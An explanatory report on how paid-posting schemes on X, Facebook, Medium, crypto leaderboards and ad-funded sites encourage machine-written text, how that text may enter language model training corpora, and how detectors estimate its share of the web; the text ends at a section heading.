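# Paid posting, machine-generated text and the training data of future language models

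## How can a paid post end up in a language model's training data?

Developers train language models, which are computer programs that generate text, on enormous collections of existing text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the public web the largest source of this text. Part of the web exists because of paid posting, which is any arrangement that pays an author according to the number of posts, views or reactions. Advertisers pay site owners by the view, some social platforms share revenue with accounts that attract reactions, and some crypto projects have handed out tokens for posts.

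Since the end of 2022, almost anyone has been able to have a language model write paid posts at next to no cost. This has led to worry about a loop in which people who earn more by posting more use models to write their posts, and developers then collect those posts and train later models on them. The loop is hard to demonstrate because it has several steps and the evidence for some of them is thin.

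### Pretraining, web crawls and corpora

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Training software feeds it a passage, say "to clear a blocked drain, first pour", and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of repetitions, this lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). That expression has no term for who wrote the passage, why, or whether it is true. A sentence from a spam site therefore affects the model in the same way as a sentence from an encyclopedia, and a phrase that appears often has more effect.

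In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that pass a check. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and code for every stage of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which makes it a good example. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that emphasized mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage on long documents, and then post-training. Ordinary web text enters mostly in pretraining, so a paid post is most likely to enter at that stage.

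The web text starts as a crawl, a bulk copy of public webpages that software makes by following links. The largest public one belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007. The whole archive holds over 300 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*. The latest instalment holds 2.16 billion pages from 34.3 million registered domains, according to *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). About 830 million of the page addresses were new to the archive.

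As Common Crawl's *Introducing warc2zip* explains, a crawl's raw files preserve what the crawler captured in a format meant for archivists and engineers. In the October release, those files total 86 tebibytes compressed, while the plain text inside them totals less than 6. An index records each page's host, language, file type and fetch status, but not who wrote the page or who paid for it. In *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, davanstrien warns that the index's counts measure captures, not popularity. A page can be in the archive even if it has had no visitors.

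Developers who care about the result don't train on raw crawls directly. A pretraining corpus is what remains of crawls and other sources after filtering, deduplication and weighting. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They used simple rules to remove spam addresses, adult sites, very short and very long documents, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion. They then sampled by topic and quality score, and 3.15 billion documents, about one in eighty of the original number, contributed at least one token to the final mix. Common Crawl pages still supplied 76% of the tokens in the mix.

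### Five links from payment to model

Suppose a language model writes two texts. One is an article on how to unblock a dishwasher, published on a small site funded by advertising. The other is a one-line reply on the social network X, posted by an account that earns a share of the platform's revenue. Each text must go through five steps to affect a future model: payment, writing, collection, filtering and learning.

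The first condition for the worry is that payment produces text that nobody would otherwise have published. Fortune (2026) quoted the optimistic view that if people cannot monetise machine-made "slop", the incentive to churn it out disappears. That is plausible for the dishwasher article, since nobody would fill a site with hundreds of appliance guides except to make money. It is less plausible for the web at large. The little-connected sites that Visokay and colleagues list include a German hair salon, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. A salon that lets a model write its "about us" page makes its money from haircuts rather than page views, so it would still use the model if every advertising network closed.

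Then a model has to do the writing, and the result has to differ, in amount or in kind, from what people would have written for the same money. Badly paid freelancers were filling websites with hurried articles before language models existed. If a model merely replaces one of those freelancers and produces much the same article, the next training corpus barely changes. But an extra article costs almost nothing to generate, so a site owner could publish five hundred of them. Thousands of unconnected site owners may also be using the same few models, which could spread the same phrases and mistakes across their sites.

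The article and the reply on X are collected differently. A crawler can copy the article only if it finds a link to it, the site's robots.txt file (the owner's instructions to crawlers) allows it, and nothing else blocks the crawler. Other blocks may be common. Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, points out that the delivery network in front of a website can block Common Crawl's crawler without notifying the owner. Blocking also skews the sample. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* gives the example of paywalled sites, presumably full of human writing, that block Common Crawl, so the crawl may contain a larger share of machine-written text than the web does. Public crawlers seldom reach the reply on X, but the platform's owner already has it on its servers and can use it for training without a crawler. At this step, the worry requires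 that machine-written text reach developers about as easily as human text does, whether through a crawler or from a platform's own data.

Filters come next, and here a little arithmetic helps. Let m be the machine-written share of a crawl, and let r be the number of copies of an average machine-written page that enter the corpus for each copy of an average human one. If pages are of similar length, the machine-written share of the corpus is

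m × r / (m × r + 1 − m).

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If m is 24% and the filters keep machine-written pages at the same rate as other pages, r is 1 and the corpus share is also 24%. If the filters keep machine-written pages at half the rate of other pages, the share falls to about 14%. At twice the rate, it rises to about 39%. These values of r are invented, but they show why a count of pages in a crawl is not enough to determine the machine-written share of a corpus. Weighting pages affects r, as does deleting them. In one scheme that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate, the pipeline discards the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times.

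The dishwasher article might well get through such a pipeline, since it is in fluent English, of medium length, and not an exact copy of anything. The pipeline would almost certainly discard the reply, because rules of this kind remove very short documents. Visokay and colleagues would not have counted the reply either, since they included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. But the platform's owner can use other rules, such as joining a whole thread into one document, and an outsider would need the owner's records to find out.

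Last, a model has to learn something from the text that it would not have learned anyway, and retain it through all later training, including post-training. Small habits of style are the simplest example. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* explains that when some kind of writing is over-represented in training, a model can end up using its words and patterns more than people do. Pew found em dashes, a familiar case, about twice as common on the web as in a snapshot from 2023, so a model trained on the later web has more of them in its training data. The presence of such text in the corpus doesn't prove that it also causes more serious changes, such as a loss of ability or a shift in what a model tends to favour.

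The web crawls used to train Olmo 3 stop at the end of 2024, so an article published in 2026 can only affect later models.

### Paid text, machine-written text and bad text

After the payment link, nothing in the chain depends on money. A crawler treats the salon's page and the dishwasher article alike. That is one reason why discussions of this subject slide so easily between text that people write for money, text that machines generate, and text that is simply poor. The three overlap, but each occurs without the other two:

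- A retired plumber writes careful, accurate repair guides by hand and lives partly on the advertising beside them. The text is paid, human and good.
- A volunteer has a language model draft the manual for a free program, then tests every command in it. The text is machine-generated, unpaid and good.
- Somebody with an evening to spare types out a forum post that gets the wiring of a plug wrong. The text is bad, human and unpaid.

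Researchers use different tools to detect whether a page is machine-written, low-quality or paid for. An AI detector estimates whether a model wrote or edited a text, while a quality filter scores how closely a page resembles examples its designers considered good. Neither detects payment. To do that, researchers would need advertising records, a platform's payout data or some visible sign on the page. The measured share of machine-written pages therefore can't be treated as the share of paid pages, and a filter that removes bad writing may leave competent machine writing in the data.

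### Contamination and synthetic data

Developers also deliberately train models on synthetic data, which is machine-written text that they generate for training and usually select or check. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic total about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens. These sources include mathematics problems, Python code, reading-comprehension questions from Wikipedia and worked chains of reasoning. The team tested candidate datasets by training on a small sample and comparing the result with further training on web text alone.

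Contamination, by contrast, is the unlabelled and unintended presence of machine-generated text in a pretraining corpus. The dishwasher article would be contamination. Nobody at the laboratory asked for it or checked whether its advice works, and nothing marks it as a model's output. The same paragraph could count as either, depending on how it got there. A finding that a model improved on a few billion tokens of checked synthetic mathematics therefore says little about what unchecked web pages do to it, and the reverse holds as well. (Researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that leak into training data. When Ettinger and colleagues write of "decontamination", they mean removing those.)

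### Where the worry came from

Part of the concern comes from research on model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity as successive models learn from one another's output. Part also comes from a claim people have repeated for several years, that Europol (the European Union's police agency) expected 90% of online content to be AI-generated by 2026.

The number does appear in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes (realistic fake video, images and audio). Its fifth page attributes to "experts" the estimate that "as much as 90 % of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". The report is mostly about crime, and Thompson (2022) covered it that way in April in *Concerns deepfake technology could become staple tool for organised crime*. Europol's definition of synthetic media included anything that AI had generated or manipulated, a far wider class than text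 by language models. The agency had run foresight sessions with more than 80 law-enforcement experts, but it credits the figure in a footnote to a 2020 book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, by the author and consultant Nina Schick.

Schick's own statements from around that time are narrower. In *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, April 2021), Schick said that some experts expected up to 90% of online audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and called this a "punchy stat". In an undated article for ICAEW, an accountancy body, Schick cited unnamed experts who expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and acknowledged that the estimate might be ambitious. Neither estimate covered text. In *The hope and peril of synthetic content* (Schaefer, 2021), Schick made a looser prediction that did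 include text, that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that all content was wholly or partly AI-generated, but gave no percentage.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Harrison's *Experts* quoted Europol's sentence accurately, but its headline changed "may be" to "will be". By January 2023, Schick was speaking of 90% of all online content by 2025, in an interview reported in PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023). In October 2025, Axios presented the figure as Europol's own estimate, without mentioning the experts or the book. Sellers of the technology made similar predictions. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025), the head of the AI video company Synthesia, recalled predicting 95% by 2025 and conceded that the outcome was hard to measure.

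The famous 90% forecast rests on guesses, mostly about video, by people Schick did not name, and not on a count of webpages. Visokay and colleagues estimated a far lower share for August 2026, 24% of crawlable pages, even with AI-edited text included. Their estimate does not fully test the original guess, though, because they ran their detectors only on text.

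## Which payment schemes reward mass-produced text?

For anyone who earns money by the view, the profit from posting is

posts × (views per post × pay per view − cost per post).

Each extra post adds to profit as long as it earns more than it costs to produce, even if the gain is a fraction of a cent. Language models mostly change the cost per post. Where pay per view is very low, lowering that cost can be enough to turn an unprofitable business into one whose profit grows with the number of posts.

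### What a thousand posts earn

X has shared revenue with popular accounts since 2023 but publishes no rate, so outsiders depend on what individual creators disclose. Sternlicht (2024) reported in *Elon Musk responded to accusations that something ‘shady’ helped MrBeast earn $263,000* that Charlie Light, whose agency runs X accounts for businesses, was getting $0.03 to $0.10 per 1,000 views, mostly on written posts. This is one agency's experience under rules that X has since replaced, but it is enough to show how to estimate earnings from views.

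Suppose an account publishes 1,000 short posts and each gets 500 views. At Light's rates, the account earns $15 to $50 for the 500,000 views, or 1.5 to 5 cents a post. A person who spends two minutes on each post would work for more than 33 hours and earn 45 cents to $1.50 an hour. Someone who could earn $5 an hour elsewhere gives up about 17 cents of wages per post, so the part in brackets is negative and each additional post adds to the loss.

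A language model needs roughly 50 tokens for a short post, or 50,000 for the batch of 1,000. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, cost 60 cents per million tokens of output at its launch, so the batch would cost three cents. Prices vary widely between models, but even at a hypothetical $50 per million tokens, the batch would cost only $2.50. The instructions given to the model add a little to this. Nearly all of the $15 to $50 is then profit, and a second batch of 1,000 posts would double it if the new posts drew as many views.

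Sternlicht also quotes a creator named Lacy, who reported earning far less than Light: $102.57 for 30 million impressions, or about a third of a cent per 1,000. At that rate, the batch of 1,000 posts brings in $1.71. That is too little for anyone to write the posts by hand, but a script running a cheap model would still make a profit.

According to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, an account needed at least 5 million impressions (displays of a post on someone's screen) within three months to qualify for payment. The account in the example has 500,000, so it earns nothing. At 500 views a post, it would need 10,000 posts in three months, about 110 a day, and would then earn $150 to $500 for the period. Software can keep up that pace, but few people could by hand, so the threshold excludes casual spammers while giving committed ones a reason to post even more. Splitting the work among ten accounts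 doesn't help, because each must qualify separately, with its own paid subscription and 500 verified followers.

The other way to reach the threshold is to get more views per post. At 5,000 views each, 1,000 posts are enough. Most of the tricks that X has tried to eliminate work this way.

### How X's rules changed

X, then called Twitter, sent out its first payments on 13 July 2023, using money from adverts displayed among the replies to a post. BGR's *Twitter Finally Started Paying Creators* (2023) lists early payouts from $1,393 to $37,050, the largest to a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Dogecoin. At first an account needed 5 million impressions in each of three months to qualify. In August the company lowered this to 5 million over the three months together and cut the minimum payout from $50 to $10, according to Search Engine Land's *X (Twitter) lowers eligibility threshold for ads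 revenue sharing program*. Robison (2023), a reporter at Fortune, received $25 that month and called the bar for joining "amazingly low".

Because the adverts appeared among the replies, a post earned money by provoking people to answer it. In October 2024 X announced that it would stop basing payments on adverts and pay instead for engagement from Premium users, its paying subscribers. The change took effect on 8 November. The trade site Social Media Today reported that up to 25% of Premium subscription payments would go to creators, and put total payouts under the old rules at around $5 million a month. It calculated that 2 million subscribers paying $8 a month would yield about $4 million for creators.

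With a pool of that kind, pay per view is the pool divided by all the engagement that counts, so more spam lowers the rate for everybody. Each spammer bears only a tiny part of that loss and keeps the whole gain from posting more. Most of what spammers earn comes out of other authors' payouts, and X may not pay any more in total.

Replies were the easiest way to exploit these rules. A reply under a famous account can reach that account's audience and needs only a sentence, which a model can produce from the post above it. Akdogan (2026), in *X Original Content Rewards*, a guide from a company that sells tools for managing X accounts, notes that such a reply could earn more than a careful post on the replier's own profile. Subscribers could also agree to reply to one another. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that people gaming the scheme in groups on the messaging app Telegram accounted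 for about half of reply spam.

On 16 January 2026 X stopped paying for replies. PPC Land (2026) reported that from then on only views by Premium users in their Home feed counted towards payment. X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it had more than doubled the payment pool and might give more weight to Articles, its format for long posts. It also offered $1 million for the top Article of at least 1,000 words by an author in the United States, to be judged mainly on impressions. These changes moved the reward from one-line replies to long texts, which a model can generate with only a few more tokens, while a person needs many hours to write them. Articles of that length are also more likely than replies to pass pretraining filters.

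Copying was another cheap exploit, and it doesn't need a language model. A post that has already gone viral has proved that it attracts views, so whoever copies it can expect far more than 500. X acted against this in steps:

- In April 2026 Bier announced that X had reduced payouts to aggregators, accounts that mainly repost other people's material, to 60% for that payment cycle. Social Media Today reported that a further cut of 20% would follow in the next cycle.
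- In May Bier said that several large accounts had used software to re-upload posts from smaller ones. X began to credit the views to the original creator, according to PetaPixel's *X is Cracking Down on Accounts That Rip Off the Work* (2026).
- On 16 July X expelled nearly 4,000 accounts from the programme in one day. Business Today's *Changes on X Creator Revenue Sharing Program* reproduces Bier's post, which lists the expulsions under soliciting engagement, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. They are not a count of accounts that posted machine-generated text.

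According to the July post, there were also 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle, and over $1 million would go back to original creators. If the two figures cover the same posts and period, a stolen post earned about 67 cents on average, many times the 1.5 to 5 cents in the example above. Social Media Today reported that by July, payouts to aggregators had fallen by about 80% since the start of the year.

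Better detection of copies may make language models more attractive to people who copy posts for money. X's detector looks for duplicated material, including copied text posts, but a model can thoroughly reword a viral post for a fraction of a cent. A thousand loose paraphrases of one joke may also all remain in training data after deduplication.

Spam also continued in replies after X stopped paying for them. In late July 2026, half a year after that change, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post, relays Bier's explanation that most of these accounts posted commentary about AI to gain followers and attract offers of paid promotion from AI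 companies. X's payout is irrelevant to this scheme because a sponsor pays for the views.

### X's programme since September 2026

X closed the old scheme to new members on 7 August 2026 and ended it on 7 September. The next day it began letting existing members apply for a replacement. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* sets out the terms. Authors now earn by the "qualified impression", which X counts when a Premium user has at least half of a post on screen in the Home feed. Each user counts only once per post, and advertised, fraudulent and artificially generated views don't count. X pays every two weeks once an author has at least $30 to collect, but it still doesn't publish a rate.

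To join, an account needs a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 Home feed impressions from verified users over the previous 90 days, not counting impressions on replies. X promises a decision within three business days, apparently after an employee reviews the application. The old threshold was 5 million impressions, but it counted organic views by anybody, so the new one isn't necessarily easier to reach. A company filing that Social Media Today summarised in 2026 put the number of Premium subscribers at about 4.4 million, fewer than 1% of X's users, though subscribers presumably use X more than most people. The two thresholds are about equal if subscribers supply one view in ten, and the new one is higher if they supply fewer. At one view in ten, the account that published 1,000 posts would have 50,000 impressions that count, again only a tenth of what it needs.

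X's rules also withhold payment from posts that an author "created or posted using automated means". Social Media Today pointed out that X hadn't said whether this covers AI-generated material as such, so it's unclear whether someone who asks a chatbot for twenty posts and pastes them in by hand is breaking the rule. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work on products for creators, said in Digiday's *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the aim was "quality over quantity". But X still pays per view, so an account that has qualified earns more by posting more, as long as the additional posts reach subscribers' feeds.

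### Crypto applications that paid for posts

Until January 2026, some users of X also earned income from InfoFi, which X didn't control. InfoFi, short for "information finance", is a name for crypto applications that gave people tokens or points for posting on social media. The best known, Kaito, tracked posts about crypto on X, awarded points called Yaps for them and ranked users on leaderboards. Crypto projects could offer rewards to users who ranked high.

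Payment was therefore by score or rank rather than per view. An author paid a fixed price per view can ignore what other people post, but an author on a leaderboard who writes the same amount as last week drops in rank if everyone else writes more. Because the prize doesn't grow with the amount of text, the contestants may all end up posting far more for the same total reward. The easiest way to climb was presumably to produce a stream of passable comments on whichever project was offering rewards, which language models do very well.

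The value of a Yap is hard to pin down because rewards varied by project and token prices change daily. For example, according to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026), the combined market value of all the Kaito tokens that would ever exist fell from a peak of nearly $2 billion in February 2025 to about $586 million by 15 January 2026. Entry conditions also varied. Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, said that the company had tried tighter eligibility and higher thresholds for its leaderboards, while some competing projects had no threshold.

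On that January day, X barred applications that reward people for posting and cut off their access to its API. Kaito then announced that it was ending Yaps and its paid leaderboards. Hu conceded that low-quality posts and spam had largely persisted despite a year of adjustments.

### Facebook and the trade in instructions

Meta pays Facebook creators far more than the $5 million a month that observers attributed to X in 2024. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Facebook's Content Monetization programme pays creators according to how well their videos, Stories, photos and text posts perform. It shows them their approximate earnings per 1,000 qualified views, which are views that may be eligible for payment. Rates differ between accounts. Creators join by invitation, though anyone can register an interest.

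Little of this money may go to text. Reels, Meta's label for both short and long videos, earned 60% of the total. Stories, photos and text posts shared the remaining 40%, roughly $1.2 billion, which Meta doesn't break down further. A related offer of $1,000 or $3,000 a month, for creators who already have large followings on other platforms, covers only reels.

The programme replaced three older schemes, including a "Performance bonus", over about a year (Morris, 2025). Briefly's *Creators are cashing in on a "Facebook renaissance"* describes growth from about 2.7 million participants to 12 million in just over a year, with Indonesian-language accounts making up nearly 15% of the total in January 2026. EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules* cites a higher count from the Australian broadcaster ABC, of around 16.2 million accounts sharing the $3 billion.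 That is about $185 per account for the year. This average is a poor guide to what a typical account earns, since a few large creators probably take much of the money, but even $185 is worth more in some countries than in others.

*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, shows how people learned to earn money from the older Performance bonus. Creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines followed lessons from YouTube influencers and bought guides on Telegram. In one Hindi-language lesson, a tutor named Gyan Abhishek scrolls through a page with 112,000 followers that posts AI-generated images of starving people and natural disasters. Abhishek tells viewers to create a similar page and promises to show them how to make the pictures with AI.

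The tutor claims that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, but this is a sales pitch, not a rate from Meta. The tutor's figures are also inconsistent, since a photo with 700 likes "must have earned $100" but would have earned $70 at the stated rate. The advice about audiences is more believable. Abhishek recommends images that attract Americans, because advertisers pay more to reach them. The viewer's country affects the formula's pay per view, and the author's country largely determines what an hour of the author's work costs, so a creator in a low-wage country with an American audience gains on both terms. X's programme is also open to residents of India, Vietnam and the Philippines, so the same reasoning applies there.

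Tutors and sellers of guides collect fees or YouTube views whether or not the method works for the pupil. X no longer pays for posts that are only about how to earn money from posting.

Two years later the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files found a similar business in video. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, traced a Facebook page called PH News Now, created on 21 April 2026. Within weeks it was posting clips of an AI-generated newsreader announcing nonexistent school grants of up to 10,000 pesos. Docot identified six clips from early May, each uploaded twice, that together drew more than 1.5 million views and 40,800 reactions. VERA Files also found at least five other pages with active monetization status that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged for disinformation. Two of them had held that status since 2019, before generative AI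 was cheap.

Koebler's and Docot's investigations are good evidence that paying people for the reactions their posts get attracts those who mass-produce material with AI, and that these people teach one another the method. The investigations are weak evidence about text, because Koebler's main examples are images and Docot's are videos. A picture of a house shaped like a rooster, for example, gives a language model at most a caption and some comments to learn from.

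### Medium and cheap websites

Medium, a publishing platform devoted almost entirely to text, gives writers a share of its readers' membership fees through its Partner Program. A story's earnings depend largely on how long paying members spend reading it, with no fixed price per view. A member who closes a dull article after a few seconds earns the writer little, so bulk producers need text that holds attention as well as headlines that attract clicks. In 2023, Medium dropped its minimum of 100 followers and instead required writers to hold a paid membership, a small fixed cost that doesn't limit how much they can publish. The obvious ways to exploit the programme are to publish passable articles in bulk and to join a circle of members who open one another's stories. Medium has excluded AI-generated stories from payment since 2024, so the first method now depends on avoiding detection.

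A website funded by advertising doesn't need a platform to accept its articles. The owner signs up with an advertising network and adds the network's code to every page. When a visitor opens a page, the network typically auctions the advertising space automatically, shows the winner's advert and pays the owner part of the price. Owners usually measure their income per 1,000 page views. Some networks require a minimum amount of traffic, but Google's AdSense does not, so a new site can start earning from its first visitors once Google approves it.

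A post on X gets most of its views within a day or two, whereas the article on unblocking a dishwasher can draw visitors from search engines for years. Suppose it gets 20 visits a month for three years and the site earns $2 per 1,000 views. (These numbers are invented, and real rates vary widely with the subject and the visitor's country.) The article would earn $1.44 in total, so paying a freelancer $10 to write it would lose money. A language model can write 1,000 words in about 1,400 tokens, which cost less than a tenth of a cent at GPT-4o mini's launch price.

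With 500 such articles, the site earns $720 over the three years. If hosting and a domain name cost $150 over that time, the owner who uses a model keeps about $570, and the owner who hires freelancers loses $4,430. A single article would not be worth the effort for either owner. The fixed cost of the site is a further reason to publish in quantity, since the first hundred or so articles only pay for the hosting.

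The main risk to this business is too few visits. An owner can look for questions that few sites answer, or rewrite articles that already rank well in search results, but other owners with the same models can do the same and split the visitors. Search engines can also demote the whole site. If visits fell from 20 a month to two, the 500 articles would earn $72, which would no longer cover the hosting.

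Site owners who depend on search traffic have to let search crawlers read their pages. They could still block Common Crawl's crawler by name, but they have little reason to.

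## How much of the crawled web is machine-written?

Nobody keeps a record of which webpages a language model wrote, so researchers run detectors over samples of crawled pages. The estimates they published in 2026 range from 10% to about 50%. They differ mostly because the studies count different things, such as all pages or only new articles, and partly because detectors mislabel both human and machine text.

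### How detectors work

A supervised detector is a language model retrained to sort texts instead of continuing them. Its developers train it on passages labelled "human" or "AI", adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The most important detectors here come from Pangram, a company that sells them. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company made the training examples harder. Pangram looked for human passages that an early version of the detector had wrongly flagged as AI, and had a language model write a counterpart to each on the same subject. Training on these pairs pushes the detector to rely on differences in the writing, because both passages have the same subject.

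Many people write a text themselves and then ask a model to polish it. *EditLens* (2025) describes a detector for such cases. The researchers had models edit human texts, measured how much each result differed from the original, and checked this measure against the judgement of trained readers. The detector learned to estimate the amount of editing from the edited text alone. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and users choose the score at which a text counts as machine-written. Open Pangram, a freely downloadable detector, works this way.

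Perplexity-based detectors need no labelled examples. They start from a text's log-perplexity, the same average of −log p that pretraining lowers. Machine-written text tends to have low log-perplexity because it consists of tokens to which language models assign high probability. But an unusual subject can raise the value. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 being asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A model that doesn't have the request assigns the answer's combination of words such low probability that the log-perplexity is well above the average for human writing.

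Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar language models, A and B:

score = log-perplexity of the text under A / log cross-perplexity of A and B

The cross-perplexity measures how improbable one model's predictions for each next token are under the other model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so most of its effect cancels out. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the cut-off of about 0.90, so Binoculars correctly classed it as machine-written. In the team's tests, it caught over 90% of machine-written samples and wrongly flagged one human text in 10,000.

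The best supervised detectors now make very few errors on clean passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested versions from June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages and caught all 297 that models had written from a short, plain request. It missed 10% of the machine-written passages when the model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, and 25% when that author was a scientist. Somebody who fills a site with hundreds of appliance guides probably uses plain requests, so cheap bulk text should be the easiest kind to detect. A newer version, Pangram 4.1, caught 96.7% of fully AI-generated documents without flagging any human ones, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

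Webpages are messier than test passages, and the detector Open Pangram wrongly flagged a larger share of them. Visokay and colleagues set its cut-off to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark, a standard collection of test texts. On webpages from before 2022, when machine-written text was still rare, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The wrongly flagged pages clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. To check that these were mistakes, the team ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

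### From flagged pages to a true share

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages, or 10%, are machine-written, and a detector has a sensitivity of 72.5% and a specificity of 99%. It flags about 73 of the machine-written pages and 9 of the human ones, or 8% of all pages. If its specificity is 95.5% instead, it flags about 41 human pages, and the flagged share rises to 11%.

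In general,

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and the same formula works for AI-text detectors. Pew Research Center reported that Open Pangram flagged 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and did not correct that figure. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, so its specificity was about 99%. Its sensitivity can be taken from Visokay and colleagues, who measured 72.5% on fully AI-generated English text that Open Pangram had not been trained on. The corrected share is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.715, or about 12.6%.

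The correction adjusts the totals but does not change how individual pages are classified. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. Both models class most pages as human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. If both models flagged equally many pages as machine-written, these two figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that over a third of the pages flagged by either model were not flagged by the other. The totals can still be close because the disagreements largely offset each other.

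### Four estimates of different things

Besides Pew and Visokay et al., two other groups published large estimates in 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) uses webpages saved by the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers online articles.

| Study | Sample | Unit | Detector | Result |
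|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, January 2019 to August 2026 | Page in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English; corrected for errors | 24% of pages in August 2026; 32.8% of English-only pages |
| Pew Research Center | 490,000 pages from 49 crawls, January 2021 to July 2026 | English-language page | Open Pangram | 10% of pages in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
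| Dolezal and colleagues | Pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025 | One English page per site, represented by its longest paragraph | Pangram v3 | 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 pages from Common Crawl, published January 2020 to March 2026 | Dated English article of at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |

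The most important difference between these estimates is whether they measure stock or flow. Stock is the machine-written share of all pages in a crawl, including pages someone wrote in 2009 and never updated, while flow is the share among newly published pages. Machine-written text can therefore make up a large share of new pages but a much smaller share of the whole crawl. The 24% from Visokay and colleagues and Pew's 10% are stocks, while the results from Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite are flows.

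Pew's 35% is in between because it covers everything published since November 2022 that was still online in July 2026. Pew notes that this is broadly in line with the 35% of Dolezal and colleagues, but the close match is partly coincidence. Pew's figure includes pages from 2023, when fewer people were publishing machine-written text, while theirs covers only the newest sites of mid-2025. Pew could also find a publication date on only 10% to 15% of pages. Pages on blogs and news sites are probably more likely to be dated than a restaurant's menu, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

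The two flows differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Graphite kept only pages that had article markup and that its own classifier recognised as articles or list-style articles, a kind of page that people who publish for search traffic mass-produce. Dolezal and colleagues accepted any page with a paragraph of at least 100 words, but only one page per site, so a content farm with 5,000 articles counts as much as a site with a single page. A page's first capture can also come years after its publication, so some of the "new" sites may be old ones, which would lower the share. Another project, DeGenTWeb, looks for whole sites that consist mostly of generated text.

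Studies also differ in how they treat text that a person wrote and a model edited. All four count some of it, but Graphite counts an article only if AI-written and AI-assisted text together outweigh human text. This rule matters little, since Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles. Counting mixed text also adds errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram very rarely labelled one "AI", but its false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed".

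Correcting for the detectors' average measured error rates barely changes Graphite's result, from 49.9% to 49.6%. Graphite's three detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8% on articles from before ChatGPT. On 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models, they missed between 0.1% and 2.0% on average. However, the models produced all of these articles in the same simple way, by expanding a 100-word summary, and Graphite did not test generated articles that a person had reworked.

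All four studies rely at least partly on Pangram. The company also gave Visokay and colleagues and Dolezal and colleagues free or funded use of its detectors, although both teams report that it had no say in the research. If Pangram's detectors share a weakness, it may affect all of these estimates. The other two detectors Graphite used, from different companies, showed a similar trend, which makes a large shared error less likely for articles.

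### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

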